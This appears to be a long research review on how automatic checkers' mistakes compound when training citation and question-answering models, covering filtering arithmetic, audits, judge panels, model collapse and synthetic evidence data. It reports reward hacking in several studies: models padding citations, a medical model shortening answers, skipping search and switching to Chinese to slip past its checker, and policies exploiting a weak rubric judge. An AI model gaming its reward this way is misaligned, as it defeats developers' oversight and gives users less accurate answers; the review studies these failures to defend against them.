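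False rejections therefore matter as much as false acceptances, and a strict checker can be worse than a lenient one. The strict DeBERTa model that Goo and colleagues tested accepted few unsupported claims but rejected 75% of supported ones. If one kind of error always passed this checker, the ratio of those errors to correct answers would quadruple with each round of filtering. With the lenient AttrScore, which rejected 10% of supported claims, the ratio would grow by a factor of 1.1 per round.

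A checker's average error rate can hide the problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues in which wrong answers multiply only if the checker accepts them more often than right ones. The illustration seems safe by this standard at first, since the checker accepts 21% of errors and 85% of correct answers. But after two rounds, nearly all the remaining errors are in the blind spot, and the checker accepts 94% of them. Testing the checker before training would not have revealed this change.

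Filtering raises the share of correct answers when the overall pass rate is below the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers, here 85%, and lowers it when the pass rate is above that. A pass rate above this level is therefore a warning sign, but developers can recognize it only if they have measured how often the checker accepts correct answers of the same kind. START's pass rate reached 95.9%, while the TRUE checker accepts about 88% of supported sentences on ALCE, but the checker may accept nearly all correct answers on START's easier documents.

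### What the illustration leaves out

Models don't copy their training data exactly. If the model moved only halfway towards the accepted answers in each round, correct answers would reach 86.6% after five rounds and blind-spot errors 11.3%. Training can also spread an error to questions where it hadn't occurred, if the accepted examples share a pattern that the model can learn. Errors without a pattern may partly average out.

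The filter will still find errors to remove in later rounds, because the model makes new mistakes on new questions and harder passages. Developers can also change the questions between rounds. Filtering then reinforces an error the checker misses only if the model makes the same kind of error on the new questions.

The illustration pools all the answers, but many pipelines choose one answer for each question. Rejecting a correct answer then does no harm if another correct answer to the same question passes. The harm comes from questions where every answer that passes is wrong. In Zhang's experiments with programming tasks, every passing attempt was wrong in 12% to 14% of the groups of eight attempts that had at least one pass.

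An answer with several sentences must also pass several checks. If the checker accepts 88% of supported sentences and its mistakes are independent, it accepts a fully supported five-sentence answer only 53% of the time. An answer made of sentences it always accepts, such as near-copies of the passages, would pass every time, so its frequency relative to the other answer would grow by a factor of 1.9 per round. Filtering therefore favours whatever passes most easily, including true but narrow answers as well as errors.

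### Keeping only the highest-scoring answer

A pass-or-fail filter treats all accepted answers alike, but AGREE keeps whichever of four answers has the highest support score, so the checker's ranking matters. The next table gives the share of selected answers that contain blind-spot errors. It uses the same invented starting mix and assumes that the pipeline drops any question for which no answer passes.

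| Answers per question | Blind-spot errors score highest | All accepted answers score the same | Accepted correct answers score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 19.1% | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 8.4% | Below 0.01% |

Writing more answers per question helps when the checker ranks them correctly and hurts when it doesn't. If the checker scores errors it cannot detect above correct answers, the pipeline selects such an error whenever one appears, which happens in more than half of cases with 16 attempts. If all accepted answers get the same score, the number of attempts makes no difference. This helps explain why choosing among four answers in the ALCE study improved results, but by less than the checker's scores suggested.

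Real scores fall somewhere between these columns. START ranks only answers that the checker has judged fully supported, so an answer with an error the checker misses gets no further advantage from its support score, though coverage or the robustness ratio may give it one.

### What the citation studies measured

None of the citation studies described so far collected human ratings of the citations after each round, so none directly measured how blind-spot errors change over time. Human ratings of the finished CaLF and START models were at least as favourable as the automatic scores had suggested, so there is no sign that such errors had spread widely.

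START's falling correctness is weak evidence that repeated filtering spreads the checker's mistakes. The ELI5 score that fell over its three rounds counts key claims, and an answer can leave those out and still have perfect citations. The drop shows that training on approved answers can damage something the filter measures badly, but it doesn't show that more wrong citations passed the filter.

Several other studies trained models against a weak checker and measured the results with a better one. They all used forms of reinforcement learning that favour an answer for scoring above the average of a set of attempts at the same question.

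### Wrong programs that always pass

Zhang studied a checker known to miss some errors, the test suites used to reward code during training. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass all of them. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests, on the same 250 problems, for 400 steps and with five random seeds. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both on problems outside the training set. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, publishing the hypotheses and criteria before seeing the results.

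Weak tests did little measurable harm. The model trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the upper bound on this difference, 0.75 points, was within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and this share stayed almost flat during training. It also showed no growth in 800-step runs with two other model families, although one had too little data to rule out a modest rise.

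These results fit the case in which the two pass rates are equal. A wrong program that passes the original tests once will pass them every time, and a correct program should pass almost every time too. When both appear in the same group, they earn the same reward, so training does not favor the wrong one. Entailment checkers are different because they often reject correct citations.

Zhang also found that most of the persistent errors existed before training. Untrained models wrote the same wrong outputs, and the weak tests passed them. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted the share of each problem's programs that were wrongly rewarded during training (rank correlation 0.80). The errors were concentrated enough that repairing the tests for 18 problems would remove about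 half of them.

The extra tests were also imperfect. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs from the first model that were counted as wrongly rewarded and found that only 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because the extra tests were faulty or the problem statements were unclear. The study used small models and short tasks, so its results can't rule out growth in larger models or longer training.

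### Criteria that a weak judge credits too easily

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong approvals did grow. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention, and a language model judged which criteria an answer met. The team compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three leading models from different companies as the reference panel.

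The team looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier, and measured how many of them the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the panel, medical | Exploitation rate, medical | Agreement with the panel, science | Exploitation rate, science |
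|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% rising to 65% | 75.8% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, the panel didn't recognise about two-thirds of the apparent progress in each interval. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the score rose until the end. A stable exploitation rate still allows harm, though, because 15% to 21% of the new credits were wrong in every interval.

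Both judges made similar kinds of errors. In 36% of the errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it assumed something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the right one. These proportions barely changed during training, so the model kept producing more of the same errors, not new kinds. Entailment checkers have similar trouble with partial support and with passages that are merely on topic.

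The panel consists of language models, which may share the judges' mistakes, but its members agreed with medical and science experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other. The team ran each setting with only one random seed, but larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth under the weak judge.

As a remedy, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the system then measures how probable those answers are when the rubric is hidden:

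gap = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric), per token

The gap is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to answer without the rubric the way it does with it. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward kept rising to the end, so it could not show when to stop. Developers can measure the gap without an outside judge, but it only helps them decide when to stop training, and stopping does not remove errors the model has already learned.

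Problems remained even with the strong judge. After the model's medical training with this judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78% when it didn't. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalised false or useless additions.

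### Citing everything

A reward can also go wrong when it credits support but ignores unnecessary citations. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task whose right answer a program can calculate exactly. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model receives a set of access rules and a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool. It explains why the rules allow or block the request by naming which of ten features, such as the tool or the user's level of authorisation, are relevant. The model cites reasons rather than sources, but it can still cite too few, too many or the wrong ones.

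The exact score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the features named, with small penalties for length and for a wrong decision. The researchers trained the model against this score and against several flawed versions of it. These included a sufficiency reward, which measured only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, and a recall-only reward, which left out precision. Before training, they measured each reward's selection error, which is how often it gave the worse of two explanations the higher score. The starting model, before any training on a reward, had an exact score of 0.731.

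| Reward used in training | Selection error | Exact score after training | Features named, start and end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 | 5.3 and 3.9 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 | 6.0 and 7.5 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 6.1 and 7.4 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 6.2 and 4.6 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 | 5.8 and 4.3 |

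Where the table gives two exact scores, they come from two random seeds, and the feature counts come from the first. Under the sufficiency reward, the model learned to name almost every feature, because adding features to a sufficient list can't make it insufficient. In one late example it named eight features when three determined the answer. In the first run, the sufficiency reward reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667.

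Random errors did about as much damage, but they also lowered the reward that the developer sees. With the decision-only reward, every answer soon had the right decision and earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

In ten further runs with different models and settings, the sufficiency reward always did worse than the exact reward, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the gap was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations the team tested accounted for the smaller gap.

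Some citation methods have the same weakness. START requires full citation recall but sets no condition for precision, so its filter would accept a sentence padded with useless citations. Its measured precision on ELI5 rose between the second and third rounds, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to add them. But SelfCite's citations more than doubled in length when the team trained on too many examples in one round, which resembles this padding. AGREE prevents it by allowing only one citation per sentence, and CaLF does so by requiring high precision.

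Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term and measuring selection error before training. They also advise developers who must choose to prefer a checker that scores too low over one that scores too high. In their experiments, rewards that scored too high did about twice as much damage per unit of selection error. But they cite a study of mathematics problems in which rejecting correct answers did more harm than accepting wrong ones. The illustration gives a reason why strictness can backfire. Scoring every answer too low is harmless if the ranking is right, but frequently rejecting correct answers means that any errors that still pass make up a larger share of the accepted answers.

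### Saying less to avoid mistakes

The closest of these experiments to citation training is a study of medical questions by Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search medical texts and answer from what it found. A checker compared each claim in the answer with the retrieved evidence, and the reward combined its verdicts with a score for matching a reference answer:

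reward = match with reference × (1 + average verdict) + format penalty

A supported claim scored +1, an undecided one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence. The score was also multiplied by how well the answer matched the correct one, so a well-supported wrong answer received a low score.

The team compared several checkers. GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that discouraged undecided verdicts, judged 86.1% of claims supported in the model trained with it. A smaller classifier trained on medical text judged 54.0% supported. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the more permissive checker, gave slightly worse answers. Its BERTScore, measured against answers written by doctors, was 0.591, compared with 0.600 for the other model. Its word overlap with the reference was 0.184, compared with 0.215 for the other model and 0.191 for the untrained model.

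The difference in BERTScore is too small to mean much. Ji and colleagues ran one seed per setting and consider the difference within plausible noise. Two other runs, in which the checker contributed almost nothing to the reward, scored 0.576 and about 0.60, so small changes in the setup can matter more than the choice of checker. The support figures may not be comparable, because Ji and colleagues describe the 54.0% as the classifier's own verdicts in one place and write in another that GPT-4o-mini measured support.

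The changes in the model's behaviour are clearer. Whenever the team blocked one shortcut, the model found another.

| Guard added | What the model did next |
|---|---|
| None | Shortened its answers from 394 characters to 130 |
| Penalty for very short answers and missing answer markers | Stopped searching in 98% of cases and answered from memory |
| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | Searched again, but shortened its answers to 141 characters |
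| Limits on searches and turns, set by the difficulty of the question | Wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese |
| Instruction to answer in English | Answered in English, with 100% of claims judged supported |

Short answers contain fewer claims, so they offer fewer chances for a contradiction. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model gave one sentence of advice, which the checker approved. The answer was not clearly wrong, but it contained very little information. Ji and colleagues think the checker did not mark the Chinese answers as contradictions because its instructions were written for English.

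With all the guards in place, the BERTScore was 0.601, the same as with the classifier alone. The team therefore recommends the simpler classifier and advises developers to watch the distribution of its verdicts during training. That distribution depends on the model as well as the checker. When the team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same classifier, it judged 85.3% of claims supported, but the model showed no such collapse, so a high approval rate alone doesn't predict one.

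### Invented references

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether training makes models invent more references when they cite from memory. On questions about real but little-cited work, the estimated share of answers with an invented reference rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for fully trained ones, or from 8.1% to 44.8% when the analysis included three more models. Most of the rise came by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Base models seldom cited anything, and Naboulsi didn't vary the reward during training, so the study can't show that the reward caused the rise. Also, models that cite numbered passages can't invent a source this way.

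### From reinforcement learning to filtering

These experiments optimize against the checker more heavily than a few rounds of filtering would. Reinforcement learning selects again after every small update, so a slight advantage can compound over hundreds of steps, while START has three rounds and CaLF at most eight. If a checker accepted 88% of correct sentences and every instance of some error, and the model copied its training data exactly, the error would become 1.5 times as common relative to correct sentences after three rounds and 2.8 times after eight. An error that started at one per 12 correct sentences would reach about one per 8 after three rounds.

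With filtering, the model also has to write an unusual answer by chance before it can train on it, though repeated rounds make rare answers more common. Ji's model, by contrast, moved step by step towards short answers and then towards Chinese as rewards reinforced each small change. Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers has no equivalent of the penalty for a contradicted claim. START's preference pairs do penalise weaker answers, so that stage is closer to reinforcement learning, and FineRef uses reinforcement learning directly.

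Arunkumar and colleagues note that selection error affects choosing among several samples in the same way it affects reinforcement learning. Zhang cites a study in which using a language-model judge to pick the best of several answers inflated the scores as much as training did, without changing the model. A pipeline that keeps the top-scoring answer out of many can therefore pick up a checker's mistakes in its first round, whereas a pass-or-fail filter needs many rounds to make them common.

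## How can the training loop be protected from the checker's mistakes?

Training can tolerate some of a checker's mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of models trained or tested with imperfect automatic checkers, mostly in mathematics and code. Random mistakes, which don't depend on the content of an answer, mainly slowed learning. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the reward reversed on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30% of the questions, so the tolerance varies by model.

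Mistakes with a pattern are more dangerous because the model can learn the pattern. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". After training with this checker, only 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate one. Similarly, if a citation checker accepts any passage on the right topic, the model could learn to cite passages that don't support its claims. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model and only seven tested a defence against this kind of mistake during training, so the evidence for citation training is indirect.

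Adjusting the checker's threshold is a cheap way to limit the harm from random mistakes. If the checker wrongly accepts a share a of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share r of correct ones, the average reward is a for a wrong answer and 1 − r for a correct one. The model learns from the difference:

J = 1 − a − r

AttrScore and DeBERTa, two checkers that Goo and colleagues tested, ranked claims about equally well, but their error rates give J = 0.44 and J = 0.22, respectively. Choosing a better threshold requires some human-labelled examples of the same kind of text. However, no threshold can catch errors that the checker scores as highly as correct answers.

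### Auditing the answers that the checker accepts

In an audit, someone checks a sample of the accepted answers against the sources. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training needs outside information of this kind. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check decides the reward.

Their proof compares two situations with the same model, questions, checker and random choices. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training receives only the checker's verdicts, which are the same in both, so the two runs produce identical records. A program that reads only this record can't tell whether there are accepted errors or which answers contain them, and it can't guarantee fewer errors without also losing correct answers. More verdicts from the same checker don't help, but knowledge about the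 task can. For example, a developer who knows that a quotation must appear in its cited passage can test this without the checker.

Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training update:

1. The model writes answers, and the checker rewards the ones it accepts.
2. An auditor examines each accepted answer with a fixed probability, such as 25%. At that rate, each error found counts four times, to stand in for those that nobody examined.
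3. The audited errors show which change in the model's parameters would make accepted errors more common.
4. The method removes the part of that change that would affect how often the checker accepts an answer.
5. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction, in addition to the ordinary update.

The theory assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer, so the accepted answers are all the correct ones plus any errors it accepts. If the acceptance rate stays the same, a fall in accepted errors means an equal rise in correct answers.

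The team tested the method on a small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code from a lookup table and write out the resulting 12 digits, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. Each run produced 320 answers over 20 rounds. The results in the table are averages over five runs.

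| Training | Answers audited per run | Accepted by the checker | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Checker only | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| All accepted answers audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| A quarter of accepted answers audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Without audits, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time. About 72 labels per run were enough to prevent this. Step 4 made learning faster, but final results were similar with and without it. With full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct after five rounds when the step was included, compared with 65.6% without it.

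Seventy-two labels would probably not be enough for citations. In this experiment, more than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, so even a small sample contained many errors. If only one accepted answer in 100 had a particular error, 72 audits would miss it about half the time, and 300 audits would miss it about 5% of the time. The labels also came from a program that was always right, whereas people disagree about whether a passage supports a sentence. Moya and colleagues leave correction from inaccurate labels to future work.

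WebGPT's contractors needed about ten minutes to compare two answers. At that rate, 72 audits would still take only 12 hours.

A filtering pipeline has no reward to correct, but when developers find an error in an audit, they could remove accepted examples with the same error or use the incorrect answer as the worse one in a preference pair. Neither method was used in the citation studies described so far.

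Audits can also supply examples for repairing the checker. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a judge to reject short phrases that had fooled it. The judge's false acceptances during training fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and the earlier collapses did not recur. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the repaired judge 9% to 31% of the time, so auditing has to continue after a repair.

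The choice of what to audit also matters. In a study of models that reward their own majority answer, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose at random. For citations, good targets include specialist text and sentences on which two checkers disagree. Developers also need a random sample, because they can't estimate how common an error is from a targeted one.

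### Using a different judge

A pipeline can use one checker to select training data and a different one to score the results, as CaLF and FineRef do. This takes little extra work, but it protects only the evaluation. The model still trains on every error the first checker misses, although the second may reveal the problem afterwards.

Another option is to judge the answers with a separate model, typically stronger than the one that wrote them. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recommend this in CuratorKIT, their open-source toolkit for preparing training data, because models tend to be lenient with their own output. The toolkit also stores the exact source text behind each generated answer, so the judge doesn't have to search for it again and risk finding a different passage.

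Evidence for this leniency is mixed. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 models by how well they judged conversations that another model had written. GPT-5.5 came second on its own conversations and seventh on Claude Opus 4.7's, while Opus 4.7 came third on its own and 11th on GPT-5.5's. The other models' rankings barely changed. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only eight of 20 models favoured their own text, while nine marked it down and three were close to neutral. Developers therefore need to test each judge on the answers of the generator it will check. Changing the judge also won't catch errors that both models would accept.

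Several checkers can also vote, which works well if they make different mistakes. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the toolkit's companion study, tested two filters on generated questions and answers. One compared each answer with its source, and the other rated general quality without seeing the source. The team concluded that the filters rejected largely different examples.

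The two filters overlapped more than that. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the data, the source filter rejected 26.3% of the examples. The quality filter rejected 68% of those, compared with 54% of all examples, so the two agreed somewhat more often than they would by chance. The team had planted errors in about a fifth of the data. The filters reliably caught answers that contradicted the source or came from the wrong subject area, but both missed most of the flaws planted in instructions. Together they rejected 63% of the data, about three times the share with planted errors, although some of the other examples may also have been bad.

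Larger panels have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. Two studies tried to correct for this overlap between judges when combining their votes. One reported good results and the other small gains, but neither trained a model on the combined verdicts.

Requiring several checkers to agree can make the errors they all miss more common than using one checker would. Suppose three checkers each reject 12% of supported sentences, about the rate estimated for TRUE, and their false rejections are independent. All three accept a supported sentence only 68% of the time. In each round, the ratio of errors that all three always accept to supported sentences would then grow by a factor of 1.47, compared with 1.14 for one checker. The extra checkers would still remove errors that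 only some of them miss.

The extra votes may work better if they aren't used as a strict filter. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 25% to 39% of the answers a checker approved were correct. Using its verdicts to weight votes improved training on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while using them as a strict filter harmed it. For citations, developers could average the checkers' scores and send the sentences they disagree on most to a human auditor.

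### Removing the cited text

*SelfCite* avoids outside checkers by testing whether the model needed the sentences it cited. Its reward is the statement's log probability given only the cited sentences, minus its log probability given only the rest of the context. The made-up probabilities below show when this works.

| Situation | With cited sentences only | With everything else | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
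| The model needed the cited sentence | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| The model already knew the fact | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Another sentence in the document repeats the fact | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| The model misread the cited sentence | 0.30 | 0.03 | 2.30 |

The method raised LongCite-8B's citation F1 on LongBench-Cite from 73.8% to 79.1% by combining training with choosing the best of ten candidate citations for each statement when the model answered. Choosing alone gave 77.5%. Many of the ten candidates were duplicates, leaving about five different ones per statement, so the system calculated about ten probabilities for each statement. GPT-4o scored the results, so the gain doesn't come from scoring the model with its own reward.

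LongCite-8B had already learned to cite from examples written by GLM-4, so this test still depended on a stronger model. The team repeated the test with a Llama model that had learned from citations chosen by ContextCite, an earlier method that removes random parts of the document to see which ones affect the answer. That model's F1 rose from 65.7% to 71.5%.

SelfCite avoids two weaknesses of entailment checkers. It doesn't reward words shared by the statement and the passage unless they make the statement more probable, and it gives a low reward to a passage that matches the statement but didn't influence it.

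The method also introduces new errors. When the model already knows a fact, a correct citation and a useless one can earn almost the same reward. When the document repeats a fact, a good citation scores badly because the model can still find the fact elsewhere. The method also rewards citations to passages the model has misread. For example, Self-RAG's false claim about Rory Tapner probably depended on the passage it misread, so SelfCite's reward would be high, while an entailment checker should detect the contradiction.

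Using both tests would cover more errors than using either alone. An entailment checker could reject statements that the source contradicts, and SelfCite's reward could then be used to choose among the citations for the remaining statements. This combination is untested.

### Keeping real data and limiting the rounds

Repeated training on model output can damage a model even when every accepted answer is correct, because rare kinds of answer may be missing from the sample. If 1% of a model's answers combine two sources in one sentence, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the next model will have no examples of the skill. Researchers call the loss of quality over successive generations model collapse.

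*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on model collapse. One group found that keeping the original real data and adding each generation's output to it limits the error, while another found that collapse can persist unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero. Other studies found that checking the synthetic data can prevent collapse.

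Luo and colleagues' experiments used reasoning questions instead of citations. After training on accumulated synthetic data, a Llama model got better at some mathematical skills it was already good at, such as questions about money, and worse at some it was weak at, such as algebra. A citation model might likewise improve on single-source sentences and get worse at combining sources, and an average score could hide the loss.

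One remedy, KITE, starts each round from the same base model and trains it on the verified starting data plus everything added since. It writes new questions about the model's weaknesses and keeps those on which the model gives several plausible but different answers, dropping any that are too easy or seem too hard. Dropping the easy questions is a more deliberate way to apply the lesson from START's pass rates, that a filter teaches little when the model nearly always passes. KITE raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over four reasoning tests from 71.1% to 72.9%. But a strong outside model supplied the training answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well KITE would work with a weak checker.

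The invented example from the section on repeated filtering gives a rough idea of how much real data is needed. Its checker accepts 85% of correct answers and every blind-spot error. The next table shows the effect of adding human-checked answers, free of those errors, to the training data in every round.

| Human-checked share of the training data | Blind-spot errors after five rounds | Eventual share |
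|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.8% | 100% |
| 10% | 9.4% | 33% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 0% |

While the errors are rare, each round multiplies their share by about

(1 − human-checked share) ÷ 0.85

They die out only if the human-checked share is larger than the checker's false rejection rate, here 15%. A 20% share of a 5,000-answer training set would be 1,000 answers, which developers can reuse in every round. A strict filter would need a larger share. With a checker that wrongly rejects 12% of supported sentences, it would reject 47% of fully supported five-sentence answers, as estimated earlier, so nearly half the data would have to be human-checked. These figures describe the worst case, in which an error always passes and the model copies its training data exactly.

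Human-written data may also help a model judge its own text more fairly. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models preferred their own summaries to those of others. Fine-tuning on any of the data tested reduced this preference, and human-written data reduced it most.

Limiting the number of training rounds takes no extra work and loses little improvement, since CaLF and START made most of their gains in the first two or three rounds. In the invented example without human-checked data, answers were most accurate after the second round. But the best number of rounds depends on the checker and the questions, so a fixed limit works best as a backup to other safeguards.

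### Deciding when to stop

The checker's score can't be used to decide when to stop training, because it rises whether the model is learning to cite or learning the checker's mistakes. In one self-rewarding run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

Developers can instead test the model after each round on a fixed set of questions with real passages that it never trains on. They would measure the checker's score, whether the answers are correct, and how well the cited passages support them as judged by people who don't know which round produced each answer.

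| Result after a round | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The checker's score and human-judged support both rise, and correctness holds | The citations are improving | Continue |
| The checker's score rises but human-judged support doesn't | The model is learning the checker's mistakes | Return to the previous version and repair the checker |
| Human-judged support rises but correctness falls | The answers are losing content | Return to the previous version and make the filter test for content |
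| Nothing changes, and the model passes as often as correct answers do | The filter finds few errors that it can detect | Stop, or use harder questions |

START's results show why the rule should include correctness. Its accuracy on StrategyQA peaked after the first round, while its citations kept improving until the third. Similarly, rewards rose in the biomedical and rubric experiments while the answers became shorter or less accurate.

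Human judgements are expensive. When about 80% of sentences are supported, judging about 500 sentences from each of two rounds gives a comparison with a margin of error of five points, or a wider margin if errors cluster within answers. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 3,000 sentences from each round. Judging 500 sentences per round would be feasible on a yearly or even monthly training schedule, and would reveal a serious failure but not a slow drift. The automatic correctness score can be run on every question.

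Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which self-rewarding models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Separate results for each kind of question, such as those that need two sources, would show such losses.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring the checker's false acceptances and false rejections on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, since a stronger model's errors may be harder to detect. In one study, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a much stronger model. In a citation pipeline, the human judgments collected after each round can also be used to calculate these error rates, because the checker has already scored the same sentences.

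## How does synthetic data compare with human-labelled data?

Human-checked examples limit the damage from a checker's mistakes, but they are expensive, so it matters how much better they are than model-written ones. Human labellers either mark the sentences in a text that support an answer, or write, judge or correct whole cited answers. Researchers have compared synthetic data with human-marked evidence fairly carefully, but comparisons with human-labelled answers have so far changed several variables at once.

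### SynQA: choosing the evidence before the question

SynQA, the method in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, trains a small model for one job. The model receives a question, an answer and a text, and picks the sentences that support the answer. It doesn't write answers itself. Most of its training examples come from a pipeline with three steps:

1. The pipeline picks a random sentence that contains a link from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. It follows the link to a sentence in another article, and sometimes on to a third.
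2. Llama 70B sees only these sentences and writes a question and a short answer that depend on them.
3. The pipeline puts the sentences back among the rest of their articles and adds up to three articles on similar subjects for each, so that the student has to search.

The paper's example starts from three sentences, which state that Michael Jordan won six championships with the Chicago Bulls, that the Bulls play their home games at the United Center, and that the United Center is an indoor arena. The question generated from them asks in which arena Jordan won his championships with the Bulls, and the answer given is the United Center. But the Bulls moved there in 1994, after the first three of those titles, and none of the sentences states where the team won its titles. Choosing the evidence first determines which sentences the student should pick, but doesn't guarantee that they prove the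 answer.

SynQA also covers conversations. For these, Llama 70B receives one article and writes five to ten linked questions, and the later ones use words such as "she" or "there" to refer back. In this part of the data, Llama 70B also marks the evidence for each answer, so the marks depend on its judgement.

The team fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on about a million examples. They scored it by comparing the sentences it picked with those people had marked in existing datasets. They didn't use an entailment checker to select the data or score the results, so this work avoids the circularity in AGREE and START.

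### Synthetic evidence against human marks

The team trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on the human-marked evidence in two datasets. SQuAD has questions about single Wikipedia passages, and HotpotQA has questions that need sentences from several articles. The next table gives F1 scores in percent. "Repeated" means that the team reused the human-marked examples to match the number used to train the SynQA model, about a million. The last column shows a weaker synthetic method, in which language models marked the evidence for the existing SQuAD and HotpotQA answers.

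| Test set | Human marks | Human marks, repeated | SynQA | SynQA and human marks | Machine marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.1 | 98.2 | 93.0 |
| HotpotQA | 84.0 | 86.1 | 78.2 | 85.8 | 54.3 |
| QuAC, single questions | 90.2 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 93.6 | 75.9 |
| CoQA, single questions | 74.8 | 72.2 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 62.3 |
| QuAC, dialogue | 69.0 | 50.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 | – |
| CoQA, dialogue | 70.8 | 55.2 | 76.2 | 77.5 | – |
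| OR-QuAC, dialogue | 59.5 | 46.5 | 94.0 | 93.2 | – |
| DoQA, dialogue | 62.2 | 51.1 | 90.2 | 90.2 | – |

Training on human labels worked better on the two datasets the labels came from. On HotpotQA, the gap was entirely in recall. About 90% of the sentences each model picked were correct, but the model trained on SynQA found 69.4% of the labelled evidence, while the one trained on human labels found 78.9%. Every HotpotQA question needs several sentences of evidence, while SynQA lets Llama write a simpler question when the linked sentences don't combine well. That may teach the model to stop looking for evidence too soon.

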